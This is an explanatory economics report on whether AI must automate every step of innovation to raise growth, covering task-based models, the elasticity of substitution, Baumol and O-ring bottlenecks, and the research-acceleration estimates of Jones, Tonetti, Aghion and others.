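# Must AI automate every step of innovation? Bottlenecks and the economics of general-purpose technologies

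## General-purpose technologies, bottlenecks and the question about AI

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed the standard test for a general-purpose technology in 1995. The technology must spread to most sectors, keep improving and so keep lowering costs for its users, and make new products and processes easier to invent. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the usual examples. The third condition mattered a good deal for the electric motor, because much of its value came from machines and factory layouts that other people designed around it.

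Artificial intelligence (AI) looks like a candidate on all three counts, and its promoters expect it to raise economic growth well above anything on record. But the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that US growth has stayed near 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that period, and none of them visibly changed the trend. The economist Timothy Taylor, in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), suggests the less gloomy interpretation that it may have taken all those inventions just to keep growth at 2 per cent.

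Jones thinks AI is in some sense the latest technology in this series, but that one could also argue it is different because it automates intelligence itself. Earlier technologies gave inventors better tools, while AI may do part of the inventing and so speed the arrival of every later technology, including better AI. The size of the benefit depends on what else production and research require, and on how much a shortage of those other inputs would hold them back.

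### Tasks, productivity and the production of ideas

Economists who study automation divide production into tasks, the pieces of work needed to make a good or come up with a new idea. Examples are fitting the brakes in a car factory and choosing which experiment to run in a laboratory. Automation means a machine takes over a task from a person, and full automation means no human tasks remain.

The usual measure of technical progress is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If a bakery bakes more bread with the same bakers and ovens, its TFP has risen. For a whole country, TFP growth is what remains of economic growth after subtracting the part that comes from more workers and equipment. It is an imperfect measure of new ideas because it also reflects other changes, such as a better allocation of workers among firms.

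The idea production function links what goes into research to the rate at which ideas come out. A common version is

Ȧ/A = δ · H · A^(−β)

Here A is the existing stock of ideas, Ȧ is the flow of new ones, H is the number of researchers, δ is a constant for how productive they are, and β measures how much harder each advance makes the next. Paul Romer's 1990 model sets β at zero, so a fixed number of researchers can sustain a steady growth rate forever. Charles Jones argued in 1995 that β must be positive, because the number of researchers had grown enormously while the growth rate had not risen. When β is positive, the same rate of progress takes more and more effort as a field advances, which economists call diminishing returns to research.

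*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) provides the best-known evidence for a positive β. It measures research productivity in each field by dividing growth by the effective number of researchers. Doubling the density of computer chips had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, research effort rose by a factor of 23 after the 1930s, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Most of that fall reflects the rise in effort, since growth itself fell by less than half.

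Economists now dispute whether this shows that ideas have become scarcer. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) object that Bloom and colleagues observed only growth and assumed that ideas move with it. Fort and colleagues linked patents to census records covering all US private-sector employers from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of research spending rose, and firms that patented more still grew faster. The decline was in the growth that firms' own patents did not account for. Fort and colleagues concede that patents are only some of the ideas in an economy, so the finding weakens the case for diminishing returns but does not refute it. It also raises the possibility that the obstacle to growth arises after an idea has been produced.

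### How far one task can make up for another

Suppose a product needs two equally important tasks, and one unit of each produces one unit of output. If a machine makes one task infinitely productive while the other stays the same, the effect on output depends entirely on how the tasks combine.

Suppose output depends on two tasks, one fixed at 1 and the other growing without limit. If output equals the smaller of the two, as when every car needs one body and one engine, it stays at 1. If output is their harmonic mean, it rises toward 2 but never exceeds it. If output is their geometric mean (the square root of their product), it grows without limit.

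These are three cases of a single formula, and what separates them is the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. More exactly, if one task becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to another, σ is the percentage by which producers raise their use of it relative to the other. For any number of tasks x₁, x₂ and so on, with weights a₁, a₂ and so on that add up to 1, output is

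Y = (a₁·x₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂·x₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 1 the formula is undefined, but its limit is the geometric mean. With two equally weighted tasks, it gives the following.

| σ | How the tasks combine | Output if one task improves 100-fold | Output if it improves without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | the smaller one sets output | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | harmonic mean | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | between harmonic and geometric | 5.3 | 16 |
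| 1 | geometric mean | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | fairly easy substitution | 30 | no limit |

When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of one leaves output finite. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build their account of automation on this property and call the slow tasks "weak links". (They write the sum without weights, which changes the units but not the proportions, so output still doubles in the harmonic case.) When the elasticity is 1 or above, enough of one task can make up for any given shortage of another. But the gains can be large even below 1. In the table, an elasticity of 0.5 allows output to double, and an elasticity of 0.8 allows a sixteenfold rise.

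The formula also explains why gains fade as a task improves. A task's cost share is the fraction of total spending that goes to it. In the harmonic case, both tasks start with a cost share of one half. After the hundredfold improvement, the fast task accounts for only about 1 per cent of spending, so improving it by another 1 per cent raises output by roughly 0.01 per cent. Nearly all the remaining room for improvement is then in the slow task.

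Many papers use a parameter ρ instead of σ. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the conversion, σ = 1/(1−ρ), so a ρ of −1 is a σ of 0.5. This report uses σ from here on to keep the numbers comparable.

### Slow sectors and fragile chains

The idea is much older than the debate about AI. *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) divides the economy into a sector where output per hour keeps rising and a sector where it does not. Its extreme example of the second is a half-hour horn quintet, which takes two and a half hours of labour however advanced the rest of the economy becomes. Wages in the two sectors move together over the long run because workers can change jobs, so as factories become more productive, the cost of musicians and teachers rises without limit.

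The effect on growth depends on how buyers respond. If they spend a constant share of their money on each sector, each sector's share of workers stays the same, and the slow sector's output shrinks relative to the other's. If they keep buying the two outputs in the same proportions, workers must keep moving into the slow sector, and growth falls towards zero. Suppose, in this second case, that productivity in the fast sector rises 2 per cent a year and the two sectors begin with equal numbers of workers. By Baumol's formula, growth starts at 1 per cent a year and falls to about a quarter of 1 per cent after a century.

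In the previous section's terms, the constant-share case is σ = 1 and the fixed-proportions case is σ = 0. The United States seems to have been between the two. Nordhaus (2008), in *Baumol's Diseases*, examined industries from 1948 to 2001 and found that stagnant ones had rising relative prices and falling relative output. He also found that their growing share of the economy lowered overall productivity growth.

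Baumol's slow sector holds the economy back through cost. Kremer's (1993) *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* looks at failure instead. Its title refers to the rubber seals whose malfunction destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. In Kremer's model, a product passes through a series of tasks, each worker has some probability of doing a task properly, and expected output depends on those probabilities multiplied together. Ten tasks at 95 per cent reliability give a sound product about 60 per cent of the time. If nine of them become perfect, the figure rises to 95 per cent, and only improving the tenth can raise it further. Within one chain, more workers cannot make up for lower quality, just as two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one in Kremer's example.

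Jones later used the chain in *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, his work on why some countries are so much poorer than others, and from there it passed into models of AI. His present-day example is the desktop computer, which has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s but has not made its owner 100 million times more productive. The computer can invert a matrix in an instant, but as Jones puts it, a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

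### A research project with two steps

Research is also a production process, and bottlenecks can form inside it. Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang give a simple example in their 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*. In their example, innovation consists of summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes, and each step depends on the other. If AI takes over the summarising, people still have to pipette before anyone can write the next paper.

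Suppose each result takes a day of reading and a day of bench work. A scientist who does both finishes one result every two days. Automating the reading cuts that to one day, a one-time doubling of output. In a laboratory where one person only reads and another only does bench work, both full time, automating the reading adds nothing until the reader learns bench work. The gain is larger if better reading also helps the scientist pick better experiments, because each result then needs less bench work, making the two steps partial substitutes.

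Ramani and Wang conclude that AI must transform all the essential steps of innovation, or it will probably resemble past inventions. They quote the economist Matt Clancy, who holds that if we cannot automate everything, "we get no acceleration at all". In this two-step world, that is true of the long-run growth rate but not of output, which has just doubled for the scientist who does both jobs.

### Two meanings of "bottleneck"

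In these models, a bottleneck is an essential task that machines cannot yet do, or cannot do cheaply enough, and pipetting is an example. But people also use the word for a missing complementary innovation, meaning a further invention, skill or reorganisation that a new technology needs to deliver its benefits. In an example that Ramani and Wang quote from Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, a breakthrough in cars requires better batteries, drivetrains and tyres as well as better engine software and safety sensors. Similarly, electric motors took decades to bring factories their full benefit because the factories first had to be redesigned.

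A more capable machine removes a bottleneck of the pipetting kind, but it may do little for an organisation that has not changed how it works, or is not allowed to. The Gradient mentions London Underground drivers, who earn close to twice the national median although the technology to replace them, at least in part, has existed for decades. The agreement, investment and reorganisation needed to use that technology are missing.

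The dispute over Bloom's evidence also matters for AI. If ideas have become harder to find, a very large supply of artificial researchers addresses the actual shortage, but if Fort and colleagues are right, the shortage is elsewhere. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* takes the latter view and suggests possible bottlenecks, including the slower spread of know-how from leading firms to the rest, weaker growth in the labour supply, and incumbents who use political influence against competitors. These are conjectures that Fort and colleagues did not test.

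Neither kind of bottleneck has to be permanent. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that the Jones and Tonetti model spreads innovation evenly across tasks, when in practice the scarcest tasks command the highest prices and so attract the most effort to improve them. The criticism seems fair, and it implies that weak links should improve sooner than the model predicts. How much sooner is hard to say, because some tasks have long resisted well-funded efforts.

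### Three questions

The question of how much AI can raise growth while people still do some of the work contains three separate questions, and a person can consistently answer yes to one and no to another.

Partial automation can bring a very large one-time gain, which economists call a level effect. Output moves to a higher path and then grows at its old rate, as in the example of the two-step laboratory. While a level effect is under way, it looks like a permanent rise in the growth rate. If an economy would otherwise grow at 2 per cent a year, and AI doubled its output relative to that path over twenty years, measured growth would be about 5.6 per cent a year for two decades and then return to 2 per cent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern inside AI research and calls it a "growth spurt". When a computation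 has two necessary parts and AI speeds up only one, progress surges and then stalls on the other.

A lasting acceleration from AI would be a growth effect, meaning that the growth rate rises from, say, 2 per cent to 4 and stays there. In the idea production function, a one-time increase in research input is not enough to achieve this. Suppose AI doubles the effective number of researchers once. If β is above zero, ideas arrive faster for a time, but the additional ideas make further ones harder to find, and growth settles back to its earlier rate. In the long run, the growth rate of ideas equals the growth rate of research input divided by β. A lasting acceleration therefore requires research input to keep growing at a faster rate than before, without human tasks holding back its use.

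It can bring growth without limit only if ideas feed back strongly enough into the making of new ideas. Growth without limit here means explosive growth, in which the rate itself keeps rising, since any steady rate eventually produces enormous output. If growth started at 2 per cent and doubled each time output doubled, output would on paper become infinite after fifty years. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for explosive growth at an elasticity of 1, meaning that a 1 per cent larger stock of ideas must raise the flow of new ones by more than 1 per cent, counting every feedback loop and holding outside inputs such as human labour fixed. At exactly 1, growth is steady. Below 1, it dies out unless those outside inputs keep growing.

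Cunningham and colleagues argue that fully automating research might not be enough to cross this threshold, because diminishing returns could outweigh the feedback even with no human task left. People often assume that full automation would be enough. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Some economists doubt the opposite assumption, that an explosion is impossible while any human task remains. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which surveys the recent models, describes one in which growth becomes explosive despite bottlenecks, provided that the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

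## Theory: what automating part of an economy would add

The simplest model of automation contains no bottleneck at all. Joseph Zeira published it in 1998, and Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, take it as their starting point. (The two Joneses are Benjamin and Charles.) Zeira multiplies the tasks together, each raised to a power that reflects its importance, so the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1. Labour does every task at first. Once a task becomes automatable, a unit of capital, such as a machine, can replace a unit of labour. Total output is then

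Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is labour, A is the general level of technology, and α is the share of tasks that machines do, weighted by importance. Capital also earns the share α of all income.

In this model, automating only some tasks is enough to raise growth permanently. Higher output pays for more machines, which raise output again, and this feedback is stronger when machines can do more of the tasks. In the long run, output per worker grows at the growth rate of A divided by 1−α. If A grows by 1⅓ per cent a year, output per worker grows by 2 per cent a year when machines do a third of the tasks and by 4 per cent when they do two thirds.

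Machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries, so by this account growth and capital's share of income should both have risen. But for most of the twentieth century, both stayed roughly level in the United States. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggest that people may invent new tasks as fast as they automate old ones. Aghion and colleagues instead assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1, which brings Baumol's slow sector into the model.

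Automating another task raises capital's share of income, while adding machines to already automated tasks lowers it, because those tasks make up a smaller share of costs as their output grows relative to the rest. These effects can balance, as in one case that Aghion and colleagues work through, where machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Output grows steadily, and capital's share settles at about a third, leaving workers with about two thirds of all income even as the share of tasks they do falls towards zero.

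Growth of this kind is a long series of level effects. Its rate is the fraction of human tasks automated each year, divided by 1−σ. Jones and Tonetti estimate that fraction at 1.7 per cent a year for US private business since 1950, which at their σ of 0.3 gives growth of 2.4 per cent. Labour productivity, adjusted for labour's share of income, actually grew by 2.3 per cent a year. The match is suggestive, but the 1.7 per cent is rough because they had ChatGPT list the tasks and judge when machines took each one over. If the fraction doubled, growth would roughly double, for as long as human tasks remained to automate and machines kept getting better.

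### Making some tasks infinitely productive

Jones and Tonetti also ask a simpler question. Suppose AI did one fixed group of tasks with infinite productivity, and nothing else in the economy changed. The answer follows from the general formula in the previous section, with the tasks collected into two groups and both sides raised to the power (σ−1)/σ:

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = a₁·x₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂·x₂^((σ−1)/σ)

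In a competitive market, each group's cost share equals its term on the right divided by the left-hand side. Call the first group's cost share s, and let AI take that group over. With σ below 1 the exponent is negative, so the first term shrinks to zero as x₁ grows without limit. The second term is all that remains, and it made up 1−s of the original total. Undoing the exponent gives

new output / old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

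This result is useful because economists can apply it without counting tasks, using only a cost share, which statisticians can measure, and a value for σ.

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of US GDP. Infinitely productive software would therefore raise output by about 2 per cent at σ = 0.5, by less than 1 per cent at σ = 0.3 and by 6 per cent at σ = 0.75. Jones told a Stanford audience in May 2026 that "we'd be just 2% richer with infinite software". The GDP share is that of the publishing industries, which include software firms, so it misses programmers who work for banks or car makers. Even if including them doubled the share to 4 per cent, the gain would only double.

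Cognitive work makes up a much larger share of the economy than software. Labour earns about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for work a person could do remotely with a computer. Making that third of the economy infinitely productive raises output by about 19 per cent at σ = 0.3 (they report 18) and by 50 per cent at σ = 0.5, and multiplies it by 3.4 at σ = 0.75. The choice of σ hardly matters for software, but for cognitive work it determines whether the gain is equivalent to a decade of ordinary growth or is unprecedented.

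Barnett's 2025 estimate for remote work is similar. According to *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, he had the language model GPT-4o classify tasks and found that people could do about 34 per cent of them remotely. At σ = 0.5 he expects output to grow by a factor of 1.5 to 3, and the formula above gives the lower figure for a cost share of 34 per cent. His optimistic case uses an elasticity of 10, at which a remote workforce a thousand times larger multiplies output by 300.

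### Where the freed workers go

The formula holds fixed the people and machines in every remaining task, so it counts an accountant whose work AI takes over as producing nothing afterwards. Most accountants would presumably find other work, and if they moved into the remaining human tasks, they would add to the work that is in short supply.

Suppose people do all the tasks in an economy, spread evenly across them, and perfect machines then take over all but a fraction f of the tasks. If the displaced workers stay idle, output rises by a factor of (1/f)^(σ/(1−σ)), which is the same formula with f in place of 1−s. If they move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 1/f times as many workers, and output rises by a further factor of 1/f, for a total of (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)).

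| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0.3, workers idle | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.5, workers idle | σ = 0.5, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 75% | 1.8 times | 7.2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 27 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 72 times | 20 times | 400 times |

The comparison is this report's own calculation. Jones and Tonetti use the exponent that assumes displaced workers move to other tasks when they analyse past growth, but the one that assumes they stay idle when they consider the perfect automation of 95 per cent of tasks. At their σ of 0.3, the gain from that automation is 3.6 times if the workers stay idle and 72 times if they move.

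If workers can move between tasks, the gains are large even when tasks cannot substitute for each other (σ = 0). Automating 90 per cent of tasks then raises output tenfold, because everybody works on the remaining tenth and gets ten times as much of it done. The table also supports Jones's claim that the large gains come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, since going from 90 to 95 per cent adds far more output than going from zero to 50.

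These multiples are too high as a forecast from today, because they start from an economy without machines. Jones and Tonetti put the automated share of US private-sector tasks at 81 per cent in 2023, when labour earned 58 per cent of income. On those figures, reaching 95 per cent with perfect machines would multiply output about 8.5 times at σ = 0.3 if workers moved, and 2.2 times if they did not. The cognitive-work example changes less. If the displaced half of the workforce moved into the other human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be 48 per cent instead of 19, and at σ = 0.5 output would double. (Neither calculation is in their paper.)

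The best-known argument that partial automation could bring enormous gains relies on workers moving. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, assume a fixed stock of inputs that can go to any task. When AI does 90 per cent of the tasks at negligible cost, the whole stock moves to the other 10 per cent, and output rises a hundredfold if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5. Without that movement, output would rise tenfold. They add that only an elasticity below about a third would block massive increases. This seems to understate their result, since their formula still gives a 32-fold rise at exactly a third.

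This is a level effect, as Erdil and Besiroglu say. They call growth explosive when output rises by more than 30 per cent in a year, whatever happens afterwards, so a one-time gain can qualify if it comes quickly enough. A hundredfold gain would have to arrive within about 17 years, since spreading it over a century would mean growth of less than 5 per cent a year.

They consider this the least robust of their three arguments for explosive growth, for good reasons. Assuming infinite productivity exaggerates the gain. If AI added only nine times the existing input on each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even if every task were automated. In 2023 they estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers, which is far too few. No one knows what fraction of tasks will stay expensive either, and if it is a quarter instead of a tenth, the hundredfold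 gain falls to 16-fold.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation model that links spending on AI to automation and output, lets users choose between the two assumptions about labour. By default, workers move freely to the remaining tasks. In the alternative, each worker has skills for a single task and stops working when AI automates it. Epoch AI describes the first as relatively aggressive and the second as extremely conservative, and the model offers no option in between. It also combines labour tasks with machinery and a fixed factor such as land, so a hundredfold rise in the output of those tasks would raise GDP by less than a hundredfold.

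Workers can probably move more freely between tasks within a job than between jobs. Jones gives the example of radiologists. In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training them, but there are now more of them, and they earn more, because reading scans is only one of their tasks and the others still need doing. A radiologist who spends less time on scans can spend more on the other tasks without changing employer. But an Uber driver replaced by a self-driving car has to find another occupation, perhaps one that takes years to learn.

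### When some tasks are never automated

Suppose some tasks always need a person. Jones and Tonetti give as examples rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and sitting up with a dementia patient through a bad night. If such tasks are 5 per cent of the total, automating the others can still make a country many times richer, but it can't keep growth high.

Growth slows because the machines' share of costs shrinks. In the model, productivity growth is the average of the improvement in each task, weighted by cost share. Suppose machines improve by 5 per cent a year at their tasks and people by 0.5 per cent at theirs. If machine tasks account for 40 per cent of costs, productivity grows by 2.3 per cent a year. Once those tasks have become so cheap that they account for only 10 per cent, it grows by less than 1 per cent, even though the machines still improve by 5 per cent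 a year. New automation normally stops the share from falling by moving more tasks to machines. When nothing is left to automate, the share falls towards zero and growth falls towards 0.5 per cent, the rate at which people improve.

That is well below the 2 per cent that the United States has now, so an economy could end up far richer than today's but growing more slowly. Jones and Tonetti chose the 0.5 per cent figure by introspection, after finding little sign in the historical data that people get better at a given task. They argue that a graduate today is probably not much better than one in 1950 at inverting a matrix without a computer.

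They also apply this reasoning to the past. They estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but taken over no new tasks, US private business would have lost at least 87 per cent of its productivity growth up to 2023. The direction of this result is more credible than its size. The estimate falls to 57 per cent if σ is 0.1, and it depends even more on ChatGPT's dating of automation. If automation was actually half as fast, the estimated advantage of machines over people shrinks from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They give no figure for the lost growth in that case.

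Coey questions the assumption that people improve so slowly. In the model, either a person or a machine does each task, and better machines never make people better at the tasks they still do. Much current use of AI looks more like people and machines working together. An electrician with a good diagnostic assistant may finish more rewiring in a day, and if such tools improved every year, growth would settle above 0.5 per cent, even if every building still needed an electrician.

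A more radical objection is that the lasting weak links may not be human tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth requires, leaving limits such as energy. The formula would still apply, but the long-run growth rate would depend on how fast the energy supply can expand. The prediction assumes general-purpose robots by the end of the decade, which is a large extrapolation from rapid progress on cognitive tasks to physical work.

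### New goods and ways round a task

All these results assume that the list of tasks is fixed, but it has rarely stayed the same. People stop doing some tasks, invent others, and buy goods that did not exist before. Baumol's horn quintet takes as much labour to perform as ever, but a recording lets millions of people hear it without the musicians playing it again. If buyers and producers can get round an expensive task in this way, that task is less of a bottleneck than the model implies.

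Jones and Tonetti reply that the model already allows for this through "new procedures". They define tasks broadly enough that people have always done them. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Each invention is a new way of doing an old task, and in the equations it has the same effect as making labour or capital more productive at that task. On this view, the recording is a new procedure for providing an evening of music.

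Defining a task broadly deals quite well with the objection that there are ways round it, but it weakens the argument that some weak links are permanent. The broader the definition, the more likely it is that a machine will eventually accomplish the task. For example, it may be true that no machine will ever play the horn in a live quintet, but the claim that no machine can provide music is much less plausible.

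New goods are harder to fit into the basic model. When every task is essential, adding one creates another weak link, so Jones and Tonetti point out that new tasks could easily lower output. But a firm would be unlikely to adopt a task that only lowered its output, so the new tasks that do appear presumably bring benefits that the model misses. By contrast, Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, calls a fixed list of tasks the conservative choice. Jones and Tonetti tried a version in which people invent new goods that need new tasks. It gave many of the same predictions but was much more complicated, and they left it for future research.

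The omission also affects their measurements. For the car industry, they told ChatGPT to list only tasks that car makers performed in 1950 and still perform today. This excluded any task that car makers had since eliminated by redesigning the car, so the data cannot show how often producers avoid a bottleneck by dropping the task.

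## Theory: automating some steps of the innovation process

Aghion and colleagues also apply their task model to research, again with σ below 1. Machines already do some research tasks, such as sequencing genomes or solving equations.

### One round of automation, or a steady advance

Suppose machines take over half of all research tasks and no more after that. As the economy grows, machines become plentiful and researchers, who now all work on the remaining half, become the scarce input. At σ = 0.5 this makes researchers four times as effective, so ideas arrive four times as fast at first. If β is above zero, the growth rate then gradually returns to its earlier level, and at β = 2 the stock of ideas ends up twice as large as it otherwise would have been. One round of automation raises growth permanently only in Romer's case, where β is zero.

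The result is different if automation keeps advancing. Let machines take over a constant fraction a of the remaining human tasks each year, and let the number of researchers grow at rate n. In the long run, ideas grow at the rate

g = (a/(1−σ) + n) / β

With σ at 0.5, β at 2 and a constant number of researchers, automating 2 per cent of the remaining tasks each year keeps ideas growing at 2 per cent a year, and automating 4 per cent keeps them growing at 4 per cent. Partial automation can therefore cause a lasting rise in growth if it keeps advancing faster than before.

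In *What if we could automate invention?*, Matt Clancy explains the same result without equations, using the strictest case, σ = 0. He assumes that each step in technology takes twice as much of inventors' time as the one before. If the number of inventors grows by 0.7 per cent a year, it doubles in a century, so each step takes a century. If machines also take over 2.3 per cent of the remaining tasks every year, the inventors this frees move to the tasks that are left. The number working on each of those tasks then grows by 3 per cent a year, and a step takes 23 years. This is true whether machines do 1 per cent of the tasks or 99 per cent, because growth depends on the rate at which the remaining tasks are automated, not on the share already automated.

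Automation cuts the time for a step from 100 years to 23, making progress more than four times as fast as it would be without automation. Clancy's "no acceleration at all" therefore rules out only growth that keeps speeding up. The 23-year pace depends on the automation of further tasks continuing indefinitely. After a century, people in his example still do about 10 per cent of the original tasks. If those proved impossible to automate, progress would eventually slow to one step a century again.

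With full automation, the number of inventors depends on how many robots the economy can build. Clancy supposes that each step up in technology allows ten times as many robots, while each step is twice as hard as the last. Successive steps then take 20 years, 4 years and less than a year. But if each step allowed less than twice as many robots, progress would slow even with no human tasks left.

All this assumes that σ is below 1. At σ = 1, Aghion and colleagues show that growth can become explosive even if people still do half the tasks in both research and production. In their example, β is one half, and growth explodes if a 1 per cent increase in ideas raises output by more than half a per cent.

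### Faster invention and the reward for inventing

If humans still do some research tasks, someone must also have a reason to pay for them. In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues describe innovation in two stages. First, a new general-purpose technology arrives as a free by-product of using the previous one. Human researchers then try to develop a product based on it, and whoever succeeds earns monopoly profits until the next product takes them away, which economists call business stealing. If AI speeds up the first stage, rivals can start on the replacement sooner, and the reward for human research falls. They conclude that as the first stage becomes instantaneous, human research stops and growth falls to zero.

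That conclusion seems too strong for the equations in their 2017 draft. The successful firm keeps its profits until people finish the second stage of the next innovation, which still takes time. When the first stage takes no time, the model becomes the ordinary one-stage model at the start of the appendix, where research and growth can both be positive. Business stealing can therefore cancel part of the gain from AI but need not end growth. Aghion and colleagues add that the problem disappears if machines do the second stage too.

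*Bridging Distant Ideas* applies a similar mechanism to firms' choice of research. In its model, an innovation combines two existing ideas, and a firm decides how far apart they should be. Distant ideas are harder to combine but bring larger advances. AI makes every combination easier, especially the distant ones, so automating more research tasks can at first lead firms to attempt more radical innovations. But automation also attracts more rivals, and a radical innovation gives those rivals more to work on, which shortens the innovator's monopoly. Beyond some level of automation, firms may therefore return to incremental work.

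Knowledge can still grow faster in that case, because the smaller advances come more often. In the model, more automation pushes firms toward incremental work only if radical innovations create more openings for rivals than incremental ones do. The model sets σ at 1, so the human tasks are not a technical barrier, and the limit comes from what firms expect to earn.

### Benjamin Jones's model of a laboratory

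Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks how much AI could speed up progress in a field such as cancer drugs or software design. He imagines a laboratory that spends a fixed budget on researchers and machines, at given prices, to make as much progress as it can. "Machines" include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. The answer depends on the share of research tasks that machines do, how good they are at those tasks, and σ.

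Start with better machines on the tasks they already do. Let s be the machines' share of research spending, and let their productivity rise by a factor of λ. The pace of progress rises by a factor of

(1 − s + s·λ^(−(1−σ)))^(−1/(1−σ))

As λ grows, the machine term shrinks toward zero and the factor approaches (1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ)). Benjamin Jones uses a parameter θ instead of σ, and his main case, θ = −1, corresponds to σ = 0.5. He often sets s at one third because salaries make up about two thirds of research spending in US and OECD figures. With these values, progress is 1.7 times as fast when machines are ten times better, 2.0 times as fast when they are a hundred times better, and 2.25 times as fast when they are infinitely good.

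For the same cost share, the formula for making some tasks in an economy infinitely productive gives a gain of only 1.5 times. The laboratory gains more because it no longer has to spend a third of its budget on machines and uses the money to hire 50% more researchers. A single laboratory could do this easily, but if every laboratory tried it at once, they would bid up researchers' salaries. With a fixed number of researchers, the gain would also be 1.5 times.

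Even the lower figure may be too high, since much of the non-salary spending goes on buildings, materials and instruments. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, infinitely good AI speeds up progress by a factor of just 1.44.

Full automation can have a modest effect if machines are not much better value than people. Suppose machines already do half the tasks for a third of the total spending. If they took over every human task without becoming better value, progress would again speed up by only 2.25 times, though it is a coincidence that the two figures match. These machines are better value than people, but not by a great deal, so replacing everyone with them saves only a moderate amount.

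The very large gains require machines that are both better and more widely used. If machines become infinitely good and people keep only a fraction ρ of their present tasks, progress speeds up by a factor of (1/(ρ·(1−s)))^(1/(1−σ)). The table applies this formula with machines starting at a third of spending.

| Human research tasks automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.8 times | 2.25 times | 3.4 times |
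| 25% | 2.7 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 50% | 4.8 times | 9 times | 27 times |
| 75% | 13 times | 36 times | 216 times |
| 90% | 48 times | 225 times | 3,375 times |
| **Share needed for a tenfold speed-up** | 70% | 53% | 30% |

Benjamin Jones calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times faster, roughly what the Industrial Revolution did to economic growth. At σ = 0.5, that requires automating about half of the tasks that human researchers do now. If the share is smaller, no improvement in the machines is enough, and if it is just above half, the machines have to be extremely productive. He estimates that they must be about 100 times as productive as today's if 60 per cent of human tasks are automated, and about 10 times as productive if 80 per cent are. If every task is automated, his formula implies that they must be about four and a half times as productive.

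So a tenfold acceleration requires substantial but not complete automation. This is a much weaker requirement than Ramani and Wang's claim that AI must transform all the essential steps of innovation. But the threshold changes considerably with σ, and Benjamin Jones takes his value of 0.5 from estimates for human research teams, which may not apply to machines.

He expects the answer to differ widely between fields. A superintelligent AI could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is cognitive, but it might speed up progress only modestly in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are a large part of the work.

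To find out how well AI can do a field's research, he proposes listing the steps of real projects and comparing people with AI on each. PaperBench, a test he discusses, divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. When he wrote in 2025, the best AI could do 21 per cent of them. An ordinary average lets excellent work on one task make up for failure on another. At σ = 0.5, failures count for much more than in an ordinary average, so an AI with a high average score might still do little to speed up a whole project.

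### From a faster laboratory to a faster economy

These multiples describe the pace of progress immediately after AI improves. Benjamin Jones acknowledges that the gain shrinks over time in fields where ideas get harder to find. If β is 2, a single tenfold jump in the effectiveness of research leaves the stock of ideas about 3.2 times as large as it would otherwise be.

Slow tasks hold back each research field, and slow fields then hold back the economy, because each field improves one part of the economy and people need the parts together. Benjamin Jones calls this a "double bottleneck." In his clearest example, health, a cure for heart disease adds fewer years of life if cancer and dementia remain, because a person depends on many organs.

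The loss can be large even if some fields keep up a tenfold acceleration. To take an example that is not his, suppose productivity growth rises from 1 to 10 per cent a year in half the economy by spending, and stays at 1 per cent in the other half. Overall growth starts at 5.5 per cent. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two halves is 0.5, spending shifts towards the slow half, and growth falls below 4 per cent within 20 years and to about 2 per cent within 50. A lasting acceleration of the whole economy therefore requires AI to speed up research in most fields, or at least in those that supply the slow half.

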